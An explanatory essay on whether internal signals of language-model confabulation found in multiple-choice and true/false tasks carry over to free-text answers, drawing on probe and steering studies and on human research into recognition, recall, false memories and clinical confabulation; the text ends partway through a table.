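# Do internal signals of confabulation in recognition tasks carry over to open-ended generation?

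## What does the question ask, and what do its terms mean?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting it piece by piece. They sometimes mix invented statements with true ones, in the same fluent and confident tone. When a model picks from a list of options or judges whether a statement is true, its internal activity often differs between right and wrong answers. It is less clear whether the same differences appear, or play any part, when a model invents facts while writing freely.

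Odalys Ferrenbach is an invented composer, so no model can have learned her birthplace, but a tester can still ask for it in four formats. In a multiple-choice question, the options might be Ghent, Graz, Lyon and Turin, and the model answers with a letter. All four are wrong, and if the instructions leave no way to decline, the confabulation is a single letter that looks just like a guess. In a true/false question, the tester states that Ferrenbach came from Ghent and asks whether this is true. Answering "true" is an error, but "false" would be marked correct even if nothing in the model distinguishes Ferrenbach from a real composer. A short-answer question offers no candidates, so the model has to supply "Ghent" itself. A request for a short biography invites many inventions at once, such as dates, a teacher, an opera that opened in Brussels and a cause of death.

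In recognition tasks, such as multiple choice and true/false questions, the model chooses among or judges answers it is given. Open-ended generation, such as writing short answers or biographies, requires the model to produce the answer. Psychologists make much the same distinction in human memory between recognition and recall. Open-ended formats also usually allow the model to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying it doesn't know.

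Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, asked a small version of Meta's Llama 3 open-ended questions about real and invented things. When asked for the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", a condition that does not exist, the model listed headaches, facial pain and numbness in the limbs. Models can also confabulate about real things. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Rod Steiger won, but the model confidently named someone else. A multiple-choice version of that question would include Steiger's name, and the model might pick it by luck.

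### Why "confabulation"

The word "confabulation" comes from psychiatry. People with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, may fill gaps in their memory with false memories. They typically believe these memories, so they are not lying, as de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* A hallucination is a false perception, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. A model that describes Ferrenbach's opera perceives nothing, which is the main reason some authors want to drop "hallucination" for language models. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) made this case early, in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* They grant that "hallucination" is more evocative and more widely understood, but object that it implies conscious experience.

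"Confabulation" is also a word for something that people do. Smith and colleagues say they do not wish to credit models with human traits. De Boer and colleagues see a likeness in observable behaviour, since both people and models fill gaps with coherent material, but they treat the underlying mechanisms as fundamentally different. In a language model, a confabulation is a confident, plausible statement of fact that the model has invented without intent to deceive. A multiple-choice letter or a "true" verdict fits this definition only loosely, because the model is endorsing an invented fact that the tester wrote.

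Authors disagree about which errors count as confabulation. For de Boer and colleagues, a model that repeats an error from its training data is misinformed and does not confabulate. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves the word for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that determines the outcome of the model's random sampling. In its example, a model asked the same question about the target of the drug Sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. By this definition, a model that answers "Ghent" every time has made some other kind of mistake. Kazei counts every wrong answer that is not a refusal, and had the model always emit its most probable next token. Each question therefore has one fixed answer, and we can't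 tell whether it would have varied under random sampling. The choice of definition matters because an internal signal that detects unstable answers could miss a firmly learned misconception.

### How often models guess, and why the format matters

Leading models still guess often. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a test of factual recall named AA-Omniscience. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), and in October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy. A model may answer or decline, and the firm computes

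hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted),

which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% in November 2026. The October figures, in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

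These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so its 11% rate applies to the remaining 42% and comes to between four and five wrong answers per hundred questions. The rate counts both confabulations and learned misconceptions. It can differ widely between models from one developer. On the earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

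*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* repeats a common explanation for such guessing, that training rewards fluent answers more than well-judged abstention. Tests can also encourage guessing. Artificial Analysis notes that if a test gives marks for right answers and deducts none for wrong ones, a model does best by attempting every question.

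The choice of format also affects grading. A program can grade a multiple-choice item by comparing one letter with a key, but free text needs a judge, which can make mistakes. Ardoin and colleagues used a second language model to decide whether an answer contained inventions, and it matched human annotators 95% of the time. Kazei had Qwen3-1.7B grade its own 784 answers as correct, wrong or refusal. A stricter automatic grader with web search agreed with it at κ = 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But people mostly read free text. If signals found with multiple-choice items carried over, developers could build a detector on many thousands of these easily graded items and run it on free text such as biographies. Otherwise, a detector that works on multiple choice might not work on biographies.

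### Hidden states, probes and directions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qwen3-1.7B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates it using the tokens that came before. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, and each hidden state has 2,048 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, outputs one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

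Kazei recorded the hidden states at the last token of each prompt, before the model had produced anything. That gives 29 lists of 2,048 numbers per question, one for the input and one after each layer. To find out whether such a list contains a clue to the coming answer, researchers fit a probe, a small classifier. A linear probe computes a score

s = w · h + b,

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The researcher chooses w and b so that hidden states from wrong answers score high and those from right answers score low, and then tests the probe on answers that played no part in the fitting.

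A direction is a line in the space of hidden states along which two classes differ. The weights w of a probe define one. A simpler recipe subtracts averages:

v = (mean hidden state for wrong answers) − (mean hidden state for right answers).

The two recipes need not agree. When Kazei applied both to refusals and wrong answers, the resulting directions lay 63 degrees apart.

To steer a model with a direction v, the researcher replaces h with h + αv while the model runs. The size and sign of α determine how hard and which way to push. Ardoin and colleagues took a direction from questions about real and invented celebrities and used it to steer Llama 3 on other subjects. Steering away from confabulation made the model invent answers about unknown things less often. Moderate steering left its answers about real things largely intact, but extreme steering made it fail on those too. In their example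 of the made-up disorder, the model replied that no such disorder exists when steered away from confabulation, and described a gradual loss of motor function when steered towards it.

### Scoring a detector

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a probe has scored six answers, where a higher score means "more likely wrong":

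| Answer | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.9 |
| B | wrong | 0.7 |
| C | right | 0.6 |
| D | wrong | 0.4 |
| E | right | 0.3 |
| F | right | 0.2 |

Three wrong and three right answers make nine wrong-right pairs. A and B each outscore C, E and F. D outscores E and F but scores below C. The probe therefore orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Kazei's best probe for telling upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B reached 0.944, though that is a different task from telling right answers from wrong ones.

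AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the table fell by half, the AUROC would stay at 0.89, but an alarm threshold of 0.5 would now miss all three wrong answers. Scores can easily shift like this when a probe is used on a new answer format, so a high AUROC there does not mean the old threshold still works. An AUROC well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means the probe still separates the classes but ranks them in reverse order.

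### Four senses of "carry over"

The claim that signals carry over from recognition to open-ended generation can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

| Name | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Item prediction | A wrong choice on a question makes an invented free answer to the same question more likely | Ask each question in both formats and compare the errors |
| Detector transfer | A detector fitted in one format ranks errors in the other | Apply the probe without refitting and compute its AUROC |
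| Steering transfer | A direction taken from one format changes behaviour in the other | Add the direction while the model answers in the other format |
| Shared representation | Both formats use the same internal representation | Find the part of the hidden state that matters in one format and show that it does the same work in the other |

Item prediction can hold simply because some facts are obscure. A model that never learned a fact will tend to get it wrong in any format, regardless of what happens inside the model. Detector transfer can hold even where item prediction fails. For example, a model might correctly pick Rod Steiger from a list but write another actor's name when it has to produce the answer itself. The correct choice would not predict the error, but a probe fitted on other multiple-choice items might still give the free answer a high score.

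A detector that transfers from recognition tasks to open-ended generation does not necessarily provide a direction for steering the model. A probe can detect errors using any pattern that accompanies them, even a by-product that has no influence on the text. One of Kazei's probes separated refusals from wrong answers as well as any other, but steering along its direction had the weakest effect on what Qwen3-1.7B wrote.

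Successful steering is weak evidence of a shared representation. Kazei used three methods to obtain three directions for refusal in the same model. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet each turned most wrong answers into ones that opened like a refusal, typically with the word "As". The measured success of steering also depends on which outcome is counted. Under one strong push along the probe's direction, 97% of 30 previously wrong answers opened like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden states produced about the same share of full refusals. A direction from multiple-choice items could likewise change free answers just by changing how they begin, which would be little evidence of how the model picks a letter.

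A failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared representation either, because the probe may have learned something specific to its training data. Ardoin and colleagues found transfer in only one direction when they trained classifiers to tell questions about real things from questions about invented ones. A classifier trained on celebrity questions was right 91.5% of the time on medical questions, but one trained on medical questions was right 50% of the time on celebrity questions, which is chance. Anyone who ran only the medical-to-celebrity test would have concluded that the two subjects shared no signal.

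That result concerns a change of subject matter, with free-text answers before and after the change. Kazei's transfer tests likewise move from one set of short-answer questions to another. Moving from choosing an answer to writing one is a separate change, and Ardoin and colleagues doubt that results carry over easily. They criticise a 2023 steering study by Panickssery and colleagues for its absurd binary-choice items, which they think limit how far its findings extend to open-ended settings.

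## How do recognition and recall differ in human memory?

A person who cannot say who wrote the "Moonlight" Sonata may still pick Beethoven from a list of five composers. One early explanation was that recall includes recognition as its second step. Kintsch (1970), in *Models for Free Recall and Recognition*, and Anderson and Bower (1972), in *Recognition and Retrieval Processes in Free Recall*, worked out theories of this kind, which psychologists call generate-and-recognise theories. Someone trying to recall a studied list first generates candidate words, for instance by following associations from one word to the next, and then checks whether each candidate was on the list. A recognition test supplies the candidate, so only the check remains. If the two steps are independent,

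P(recall) = P(generate) × P(recognise),

and the chance of recalling a word can never be higher than the chance of recognising it.

Kintsch could cite the puzzling finding that people recall common words better than rare ones but recognise rare words better. Common words come to mind more easily, which helps recall, but people can more easily tell whether a rare word was on the list they studied.

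### Words that people recall but fail to recognise

Tulving and Thomson (1973), in *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory*, used a four-step procedure and found conditions in which people recall items that they fail to recognize.

1. Participants studied 24 target words, each next to a weakly related cue, such as "glue" beside CHAIR. Earlier practice lists had taught them to expect the cues at the test.
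2. The experimenters gave them a strong associate of each target that had not been on the list, such as "table", and asked them to write down the words it brought to mind. Participants produced most of the targets this way, including "chair".
3. They then circled any words they had just written that they recognised from the study list. They circled only about 24% of the targets they had produced.
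4. Finally they saw the original cues again. Given "glue", and so on through the list, they recalled about 63% of the targets.

Participants recalled many words that they had failed to recognise a few minutes earlier, even though they had generated and written down those words themselves, so generating them was not the difficulty. Tulving explained this by encoding specificity, the idea that retrieval works better when information present at learning is present again at the test. Lancaster University's *Encoding specificity* gives the example of a person who memorises "tree" as part of "apple tree" and then has more trouble recognising the word in "family tree".

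In *A Semantic Interpretation of Encoding Specificity*, Reder, Anderson and Bjork (1974) defended generate-and-recognise theory by arguing that people store particular senses of a word. A participant who thinks of the chair that goes with a table may never generate the chair that someone glued together, and so never recognise it. This reading preserves the theory, but the items are now word senses rather than strings of letters. The procedure also gave recall an advantage, because the recall test restored the original cue and the recognition test did not. The experiment shows that people cannot always recognise what they can recall, although recall is not generally easier than recognition.

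### Familiarity and recollection

Recognition may itself involve two processes. Mandler (1980), in *Recognizing*, proposed that people detect familiarity and also search memory for details. In his example, a bus passenger sees a man and is sure of having seen him before, but can't say where. The passenger tries out possible settings, such as work or television, and then realises that the man is the butcher from the supermarket. The initial feeling of having seen him is familiarity, and remembering who he is is recollection. Theories that assume both processes are called dual-process theories, and Yonelinas (2002), in *The Nature of Recollection and Familiarity*, reviewed thirty years of research on them.

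Familiarity is faster than recollection. According to *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory* (Cortes, Greve and colleagues, 2007), electrical recordings from the scalp link familiarity to activity about 300 to 500 milliseconds after an item appears, and recollection to activity at about 500 to 800 milliseconds. People who must answer very quickly rely mainly on familiarity. Many researchers also attribute familiarity to the perirhinal cortex and recollection to the nearby hippocampus, but Cortes and colleagues consider that division unsettled.

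Familiarity also needs much less storage, at least in simple models of nerve networks. Cortes and colleagues analysed a network of N artificial neurons whose connections store M patterns. From the connections one can compute a single number for any pattern, its energy. The energy averages −(N + M) for a stored pattern and −M for a new one, with a standard deviation of √(2M) in both cases. The averages thus differ by N, and as the network stores more patterns the spread grows until it swamps the difference. The two are equal when

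N = √(2M), or M = N²/2.

A familiarity judgement needs one bit per pattern, old or new, while recall has to rebuild the whole pattern. In a network of 1,000 neurons, the familiarity signals for old and new patterns differ by one standard deviation when 500,000 patterns are stored. This modest difference would give an AUROC of about 0.76. The number of patterns that such a network can recall in full grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. In an experiment from the early 1970s that Cortes and colleagues describe, people saw 10,000 pictures once each and later recognised most of them.

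Neither recollection nor familiarity quite describes ordinary factual knowledge. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France usually doesn't remember learning it, but their knowledge is more than a feeling that the sentence sounds familiar. Kihlstrom (2020) therefore divides recognition, in *Varieties of recollective experience*, into remembering a past episode; knowing, which resembles retrieving a general fact; and feeling, a judgement of familiarity. Most of the evidence for dual-process theory comes from tests of memory for recently studied lists, so it may not apply directly to quiz questions.

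### False fame

A feeling of familiarity doesn't reveal its cause. Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, used this to make unknown people seem famous. They had 64 students read aloud a list that mixed moderately famous names, such as Minnie Pearl, with unknown ones, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Half of the students also listened to a stream of digits and pressed a key whenever they heard three odd numbers in a row, which left little attention for the names. All the students then judged whether names were famous, including both names from the list and new ones.

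Reading a non-famous name earlier made students more likely to call it famous. The rate rose from 13% to 25% among those who had read with full attention and from 14% to 25% among those who had read with divided attention. Dividing attention therefore made almost no difference to false fame, although it badly damaged memory for the list. Students who had read with full attention recognised 65% of the old names and mistook 4% of the new names for old ones, compared with 43% and 13% for those who had read with divided attention.

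In the second experiment, 40 students read a list of only non-famous names, and the researchers told them this before the fame test. Anyone who recollected reading a name could now reject it with certainty, while familiarity still inclined students to answer "famous".

| Attention while reading | New non-famous names called famous | Previously read non-famous names called famous |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 31% | 19% |
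| Divided | 17% | 27% |

Students with full attention used their memory of the list to reject the names, while those with divided attention still found the names familiar but often could not place them. Dividing attention during the fame test had a similar effect in a third experiment, where false fame was 14% for new names and 28% for old ones. The researchers excluded 11 students from that experiment for missing too many digit runs. Students who did poorly on the listening task tended to reject old names much as the full-attention group did, perhaps because they could not stop checking their memory. Jacoby and other colleagues found that a longer delay between reading and testing can also produce false fame.

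The raw rates in the second experiment understate the familiarity of the old names, because students rejected any name they recognised. Jacoby and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the rate for old names by the share of old names that students did not recognise. In the full-attention group, students recognised 63% of old names on a separate test, so the corrected rate is 0.19 / (1 − 0.63) = 0.51, against 0.31 for new names. The corresponding rates in the divided-attention group are 0.39 for old names and 0.19 for new names. The difference is 20 percentage points in both groups, so dividing attention seems to have weakened recognition of the list without reducing familiarity.

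### Estimating the two processes

Jacoby (1991), in *A Process Dissociation Framework*, turned this reasoning into a general method. In a typical version, participants see one list of words and hear another, and then take two kinds of test. On the inclusion test they call a word "old" if it came from either list. On the exclusion test they call a word "old" only if they heard it, and must reject words they saw. Consider a word that they saw. On the inclusion test they accept it if they recollect it, or if recollection fails and it feels familiar. On the exclusion test they wrongly accept it only if it feels familiar and they do not recollect seeing it. Writing R for the probability of recollection and F for the probability that familiarity is enough for an "old" response,

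inclusion = R + F(1 − R)

exclusion = F(1 − R).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives R = inclusion − exclusion, and then F = exclusion / (1 − R).

Suppose people accept 70% of the seen words on the inclusion test and 30% on the exclusion test. Then recollection is R = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, and familiarity is F = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. Another group, who studied the words while distracted, accepts 60% and 40%, so R = 0.20 and F = 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50. Distraction has halved recollection and left familiarity unchanged, even though the second group made more errors on the exclusion test.

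The equations hold only if recollection and familiarity are independent, and if each has the same strength on both tests. Familiarity should also work automatically, regardless of how people approach the test. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* reports experiments in which estimates of familiarity changed with the mix of old words on the tests and with whether people took the tests under full or divided attention. An estimate of familiarity may thus partly reflect the design of the test.

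### One process or two?

Some psychologists think a single quantity is enough. They draw on signal detection theory, which engineers developed to describe how an observer tells a faint signal from noise. Every test word has some memory strength, studied words have more on average, and a person says "old" when the strength exceeds a criterion. The distance between the average strengths of old and new words, measured in standard deviations, is

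d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where a hit is an old word called old, a false alarm is a new word called old, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In the first false fame experiment, the average recognition rates give a d′ of about 2.1 with full attention and 0.95 with divided attention. On a single-process account, distraction simply weakened the memories. What people experience as recollection is then just very high strength, and the butcher on the bus is a memory of middling strength.

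Much of the dispute has been about how hits and false alarms rise together as people relax their criterion for calling a word old. If old and new words differ only in average strength, the curve of hits against false alarms is symmetrical. Real curves are usually lopsided, with more confident hits than that model allows. Yonelinas attributes the extra hits to recollection, which in his model either succeeds or fails, while familiarity varies by degrees. Single-process theorists reply that studying a list strengthens some words much more than others, and that this wider spread of strengths makes the curve lopsided in the same way.

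The shape of the curve for single words has not settled whether recognition relies on one process or two. Dual-process theorists put more weight on tests in which people must remember which words went together or where each one came from, because the older single-strength models fit those results poorly. False fame is also hard to explain with a single strength, since dividing attention changed list recognition but not the gain in fame, though people were judging different things in the two tests. Wixted (2007), in *Dual-Process Theory and Signal-Detection Theory of Recognition Memory*, proposed a compromise in which recollection and familiarity both vary by degrees and people add them into one overall strength before deciding. If that is right, two processes exist, but researchers cannot tell from a simple "old" or "new" response which of them produced it.

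### Remembering words that were never on the list

*Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995) revived a procedure that James Deese devised in the 1950s. Participants hear a list of words, such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", that are all associated with one missing word, in this case "sleep". The Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) procedure produces errors in both recall and recognition.

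In the first experiment, participants heard six lists of twelve words and wrote down what they remembered after each, with instructions not to guess. They wrote down 65% of the words they had heard, and they wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists. On a later recognition test, they called the missing words old 84% of the time, close to the 86% for words they had heard. They called unrelated new words old only about 2% of the time.

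The second experiment used lists of fifteen words. Participants recalled some lists immediately and did arithmetic after others. False recall rose to 55%. On the recognition test, participants accepted 81% of the missing words for lists they had recalled and 72% for lists followed by arithmetic. The earlier recall test made false recognition more common, perhaps because some participants had already written the missing word down. Even without that test, false recognition (72%) exceeded false recall (55%), but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the recognition test supplies the missing word.

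Familiarity does not seem to fully explain these errors, although a word related to fifteen recent words ought to feel familiar. Roediger and McDermott also asked participants whether they remembered something specific about hearing each word or merely knew that it had been on the list. For lists followed by arithmetic, participants claimed to remember hearing 38% of the missing words and 41% of the studied words. For lists they had recalled, the figures were 58% and 57%. People can therefore claim to recollect an event that did not happen.

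The size of the effect depends heavily on the list. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists built to produce the error. For the most effective lists, at least 60% of participants falsely remembered the missing word. People can make the error without careful study. In *Creating False Memories of Words With or Without Recognition of List Items*, people falsely recognised related words even when each list word had appeared for only 20 milliseconds.

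### Mistakes about where a memory came from

A participant who hears "bed, rest, awake" may think of "sleep" and later remember hearing it. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) provides a framework for such errors, in which people infer where a memory came from by its content because memories carry no record of their origin. Memories of perceived events tend to have more sights, sounds and surroundings, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of the effort of imagining. Most of these judgements are quick and rough, so an imagined scene with unusually vivid detail can be mistaken for a real event. People can also reason more slowly, for example by asking whether they could have been in the place they seem to remember.

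Source monitoring includes everyday judgments such as whether someone took a pill or only thought about taking it. *Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia entry, gives this example and also describes a failure, in which someone tells a joke to the person they heard it from because they remember the joke but not who told it.

A source error and a familiarity error can lead to the same wrong statement. Suppose someone says a newspaper reported an alien landing. If they read the story in a tabloid and remember its contents, they are wrong only about the source. If they never read such a story, but the claim sounds familiar because it resembles several films, the error comes from a feeling of familiarity not tied to any particular event. Asking "Have you read this before?" separates the two cases, because "yes" is correct in the first and false recognition in the second. Asking for details can also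 help, because the tabloid reader can supply some and a person with only a feeling of familiarity should have none, though the DRM results show that people sometimes supply them anyway.

The categories overlap. Johnson and colleagues also discuss misattributed familiarity, and false fame fits both descriptions because the students had seen the name before and mistook the effect of recently reading it for a sign of fame. Patients who confabulate may also mistake the origin of what comes to mind, but their memory disorders make it harder to compare them with healthy students.

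### Choosing whether to answer

Recall tests also usually let people leave out anything they are unsure of, while recognition tests usually make them answer every item. This difference created an apparent paradox. Laboratory researchers found that people did better on recognition tests, but researchers who studied eyewitnesses advised the police to trust free narratives over answers to specific questions.

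In *Memory in Naturalistic and Laboratory Contexts*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1994) separated the effect of answer format from the effect of being free to skip questions. They gave 89 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions. Half of the students produced their own answers and half chose from five options. In each group, some had to answer every question and others could skip questions. Students earned one shekel for each right answer, lost one for each wrong answer, and neither earned nor lost money for a skipped question. Koriat and Goldsmith scored quantity, the share of all questions answered correctly, separately from accuracy, the share of given answers that were correct.

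| Test format | Quantity, forced to answer | Quantity, free to skip | Accuracy, forced to answer | Accuracy, free to skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 47.6% | 47.8% | 47.6% | 76.6% |
| Recognition | 67.0% | 61.5% | 67.0% | 76.9% |

The usual comparison of free recall with forced recognition reproduces the paradox that recognition produces more correct answers, but a larger share of recall answers are correct. When both groups could skip questions, their accuracy was almost identical, so recall had seemed more accurate because only that group could skip. The test format mainly changed how many answers people got right, and lucky guesses explain part of that difference. If people who did not know an answer had picked at random among the five options, a forced recognition score of 67% would correspond to knowing about 59% of the answers, which is still more than the 47.6% in forced recall.

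Students were fairly good at choosing what to skip. Those on the recall test skipped 23.1 questions on average and got 14.4% of them right when the experimenters later made them answer. Those on the recognition test skipped 11.8 and later got 31.1% of them right, not far above the 20% expected from blind guessing.

To explain how people choose whether to answer, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, divided answering into retrieval, monitoring and control. Retrieval produces a best candidate. Monitoring assesses the probability that it is right, Pₐ. Control compares Pₐ with a threshold, P_rc, which depends on the stakes, and the person volunteers the answer only if Pₐ reaches that threshold. A student who is 70% sure that Augustus was the first Roman emperor should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer is small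 and stay silent if it is large. Withholding answers this way improves accuracy only if confidence tracks correctness. If the two are unrelated, it removes right and wrong answers at the same rate.

In their experiment, 71 students first answered every question and rated their confidence, then took the same test again with permission to skip. A right answer earned one shekel, while an error lost some students one shekel and others ten. If we ignore a promise that nobody would end up owing money, answering has a positive expected payoff when confidence is above 50% with the small penalty and above 10/11, or about 91%, with the large one. In recall, accuracy on the questions students answered was 46.7% when they had to answer everything, 76.4% with the small penalty and 88.1% with the large one. In recognition, it was 63.5%, 84.4% and 91.1%. But skipping also reduced the total number of right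 answers. With the large penalty, students correctly answered only 38.5% of all questions in recall and 43.6% in recognition.

Students also judged their own answers better in recall than in recognition. Koriat and Goldsmith measured this with gamma, which uses the same right-wrong pairs as AUROC but leaves out ties, and subtracts the share ordered wrongly from the share ordered correctly. Gamma averaged 0.87 for recall and 0.68 for recognition, so confidence ordered about 94% and 84% of the untied pairs correctly. Students taking the recall test used the bottom of the confidence scale more than twice as often as those taking the recognition test. In recall, people can tell they are guessing when nothing comes to mind, but a recognition list always includes something plausible to choose. In both formats, confidence predicted whether students volunteered an answer better than it predicted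 whether the answer was right. They relied on their confidence more than its accuracy warranted, presumably because they had no better guide.

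## In people, do recognition errors predict confabulation?

The students who mistook Sebastian Weisdorf for a celebrity had healthy brains, but after some kinds of brain damage, people produce false memories about where they are and what they did that morning. Clinicians sometimes call this "honest lying", according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes a 58-year-old woman with severe memory loss after an artery burst in her brain. She did not believe she was in a hospital, and walked into another patient's room saying it was her living room. One morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse, explaining that her little boy had not been fed, although all her children were adults.

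If people who confabulate also tend to call new items old, a simple recognition test could show who is prone to it. In amnesic patients, ordinary recognition errors predict confabulation poorly. One unusual recognition test predicts it much better, but only in patients who act on their false memories.

### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

Neurologists have long distinguished provoked confabulations, which questions or memory tests elicit, from spontaneous ones, which patients offer unprompted. Several authors considered spontaneous confabulation a more severe form of the same disorder. Schnider and colleagues measured provoked confabulation by counting intrusions, the wrong words a patient produced when recalling a 16-word list. Healthy people produce about one over the whole test. They classed a patient as a spontaneous confabulator if the patient ever acted on a confabulation. A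 patient who talked about giving a speech to parliament would qualify only after acting on the idea, for example by packing a bag.

The researchers studied 16 patients, none of whom could recall more than four of the words after a delay. Six were spontaneous confabulators, but as a group they produced no more intrusions than the other ten. The woman with the suitcase, whom the researchers considered the most severe case, produced none. Another woman, who had been hit by a car, produced 37 intrusions, many of them words from other tests, yet she never confabulated in conversation.

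Intrusions are errors of recall, so they can be compared directly with errors of recognition. The patients also took three recognition tests, with drawings of objects, meaningless designs and invented words. The correlations between intrusions and false positives (new items that a patient called old) were 0.21, −0.02 and 0.12. In a group this small, a correlation had to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

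Those three tests changed both the answer format and the material, but the word-list test changed only the format, because patients first recalled the words and later had to recognise them among new ones. Patients who produced more wrong words in recall tended to accept fewer wrong words in recognition (correlation −0.61). Schnider and colleagues suggest that some patients search their damaged memories more widely and so recall more words, both right and wrong. Patients who produced more wrong words in recall also did better on a test of producing words quickly.

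*Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012), a later study of 29 amnesic patients by the same group, did not confirm the negative correlation; the coefficient was −0.02. No other cognitive measure predicted intrusions either. In both studies, patients who invented more words in recall were no more likely to accept wrong ones in recognition.

### Questions about people who do not exist

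An old explanation of confabulation is that patients fill gaps in their memory to avoid embarrassment. Schnider and colleagues tested this with 15 questions about invented people, places and words, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" Like the questions about Odalys Ferrenbach, these have no answer that anyone could know. Healthy people answered 0.8 of them on average, spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other amnesic patients 1.1. The differences were not statistically significant, and only three patients answered more than any healthy participant did. The number of invented answers was almost uncorrelated with the number of intrusions (0.16).

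Nahum and colleagues compared the same kind of trick questions with a questionnaire about patients' own lives, the date, their surroundings and general facts. They call false answers to the questionnaire momentary confabulations. This time the correlation was 0.69, which they read as some support for gap-filling. But it depends heavily on one man, who had the highest score on both measures. Only 15 patients took both, and without him their published scores give a correlation of about 0.30.

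*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* rejects the gap-filling explanation because confabulating patients don't confabulate every time their memory fails. When asked who was president of Mexico in 1975, they can say they don't know, as most people would. So a patient may be quite wrong about that morning's events and still not invent a fact about an unfamiliar name.

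### Taking the same recognition test twice

A continuous recognition task did separate spontaneous confabulators from other patients. Schnider and colleagues showed patients a series of 120 drawings, each for two seconds. The series included 40 repeats, because eight drawings came back five times each. The other 72 drawings appeared only once. For every drawing, patients had to say whether they had already seen it in that run.

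In the first run, patients could identify repeats by familiarity alone, because any drawing they had already seen in the test was a repeat. The second run, an hour later, used the same drawings, but eight that had appeared only once now repeated, and the ones that had repeated now appeared once. The researchers told patients to forget the earlier test and report only repeats within the new run. Every drawing could now feel familiar from the start, so patients had to tell whether they had seen it in this run or only in the earlier one.

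The researchers measured confusion between the runs as

(false positives in run 2 / hits in run 2) − (false positives in run 1 / hits in run 1),

where a hit is a repeat that the patient correctly reports. Suppose a patient reports 32 repeats in each run, and wrongly accepts 4 drawings in the first run and 20 in the second. The score is 20/32 − 4/32 = 0.50. Dividing by hits makes some allowance for patients who remember little or who say "yes" whenever they are unsure.

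Spontaneous confabulators did about as well as the other amnesic patients in the first run. But all five spontaneous confabulators who took the second run had higher confusion scores than every other amnesic patient and every healthy participant. The other amnesic patients had about the same confusion scores as healthy people. However, confusion between runs did not predict intrusions (the correlation was −0.20).

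The second run resembles the exclusion test in Jacoby's process dissociation method, where people must reject familiar words that came from the wrong list. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, argues that the two tests measure different things, because exclusion tests take conscious effort, while healthy people respond about as quickly in the second run as in the first and make very few errors. In earlier work by Johnson and colleagues, tests of source memory failed to separate confabulating from non-confabulating patients. Schnider concludes that patients who act on their confabulations have lost reality filtering, his term for an automatic sense of whether a memory belongs to the present.

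The 2012 study again found higher confusion scores among the patients who acted on their confabulations, averaging 0.52 against 0.18 for the others. It also compared several recognition measures with intrusions and with false answers to the questionnaire:

| Recognition measure | Correlation with intrusions | Correlation with false answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| New words called old on the word-list test | −0.02 | 0.12 |
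| Recognition score in run 1 | 0.16 | −0.21 |
| Confusion between runs | 0.22 | 0.69 |

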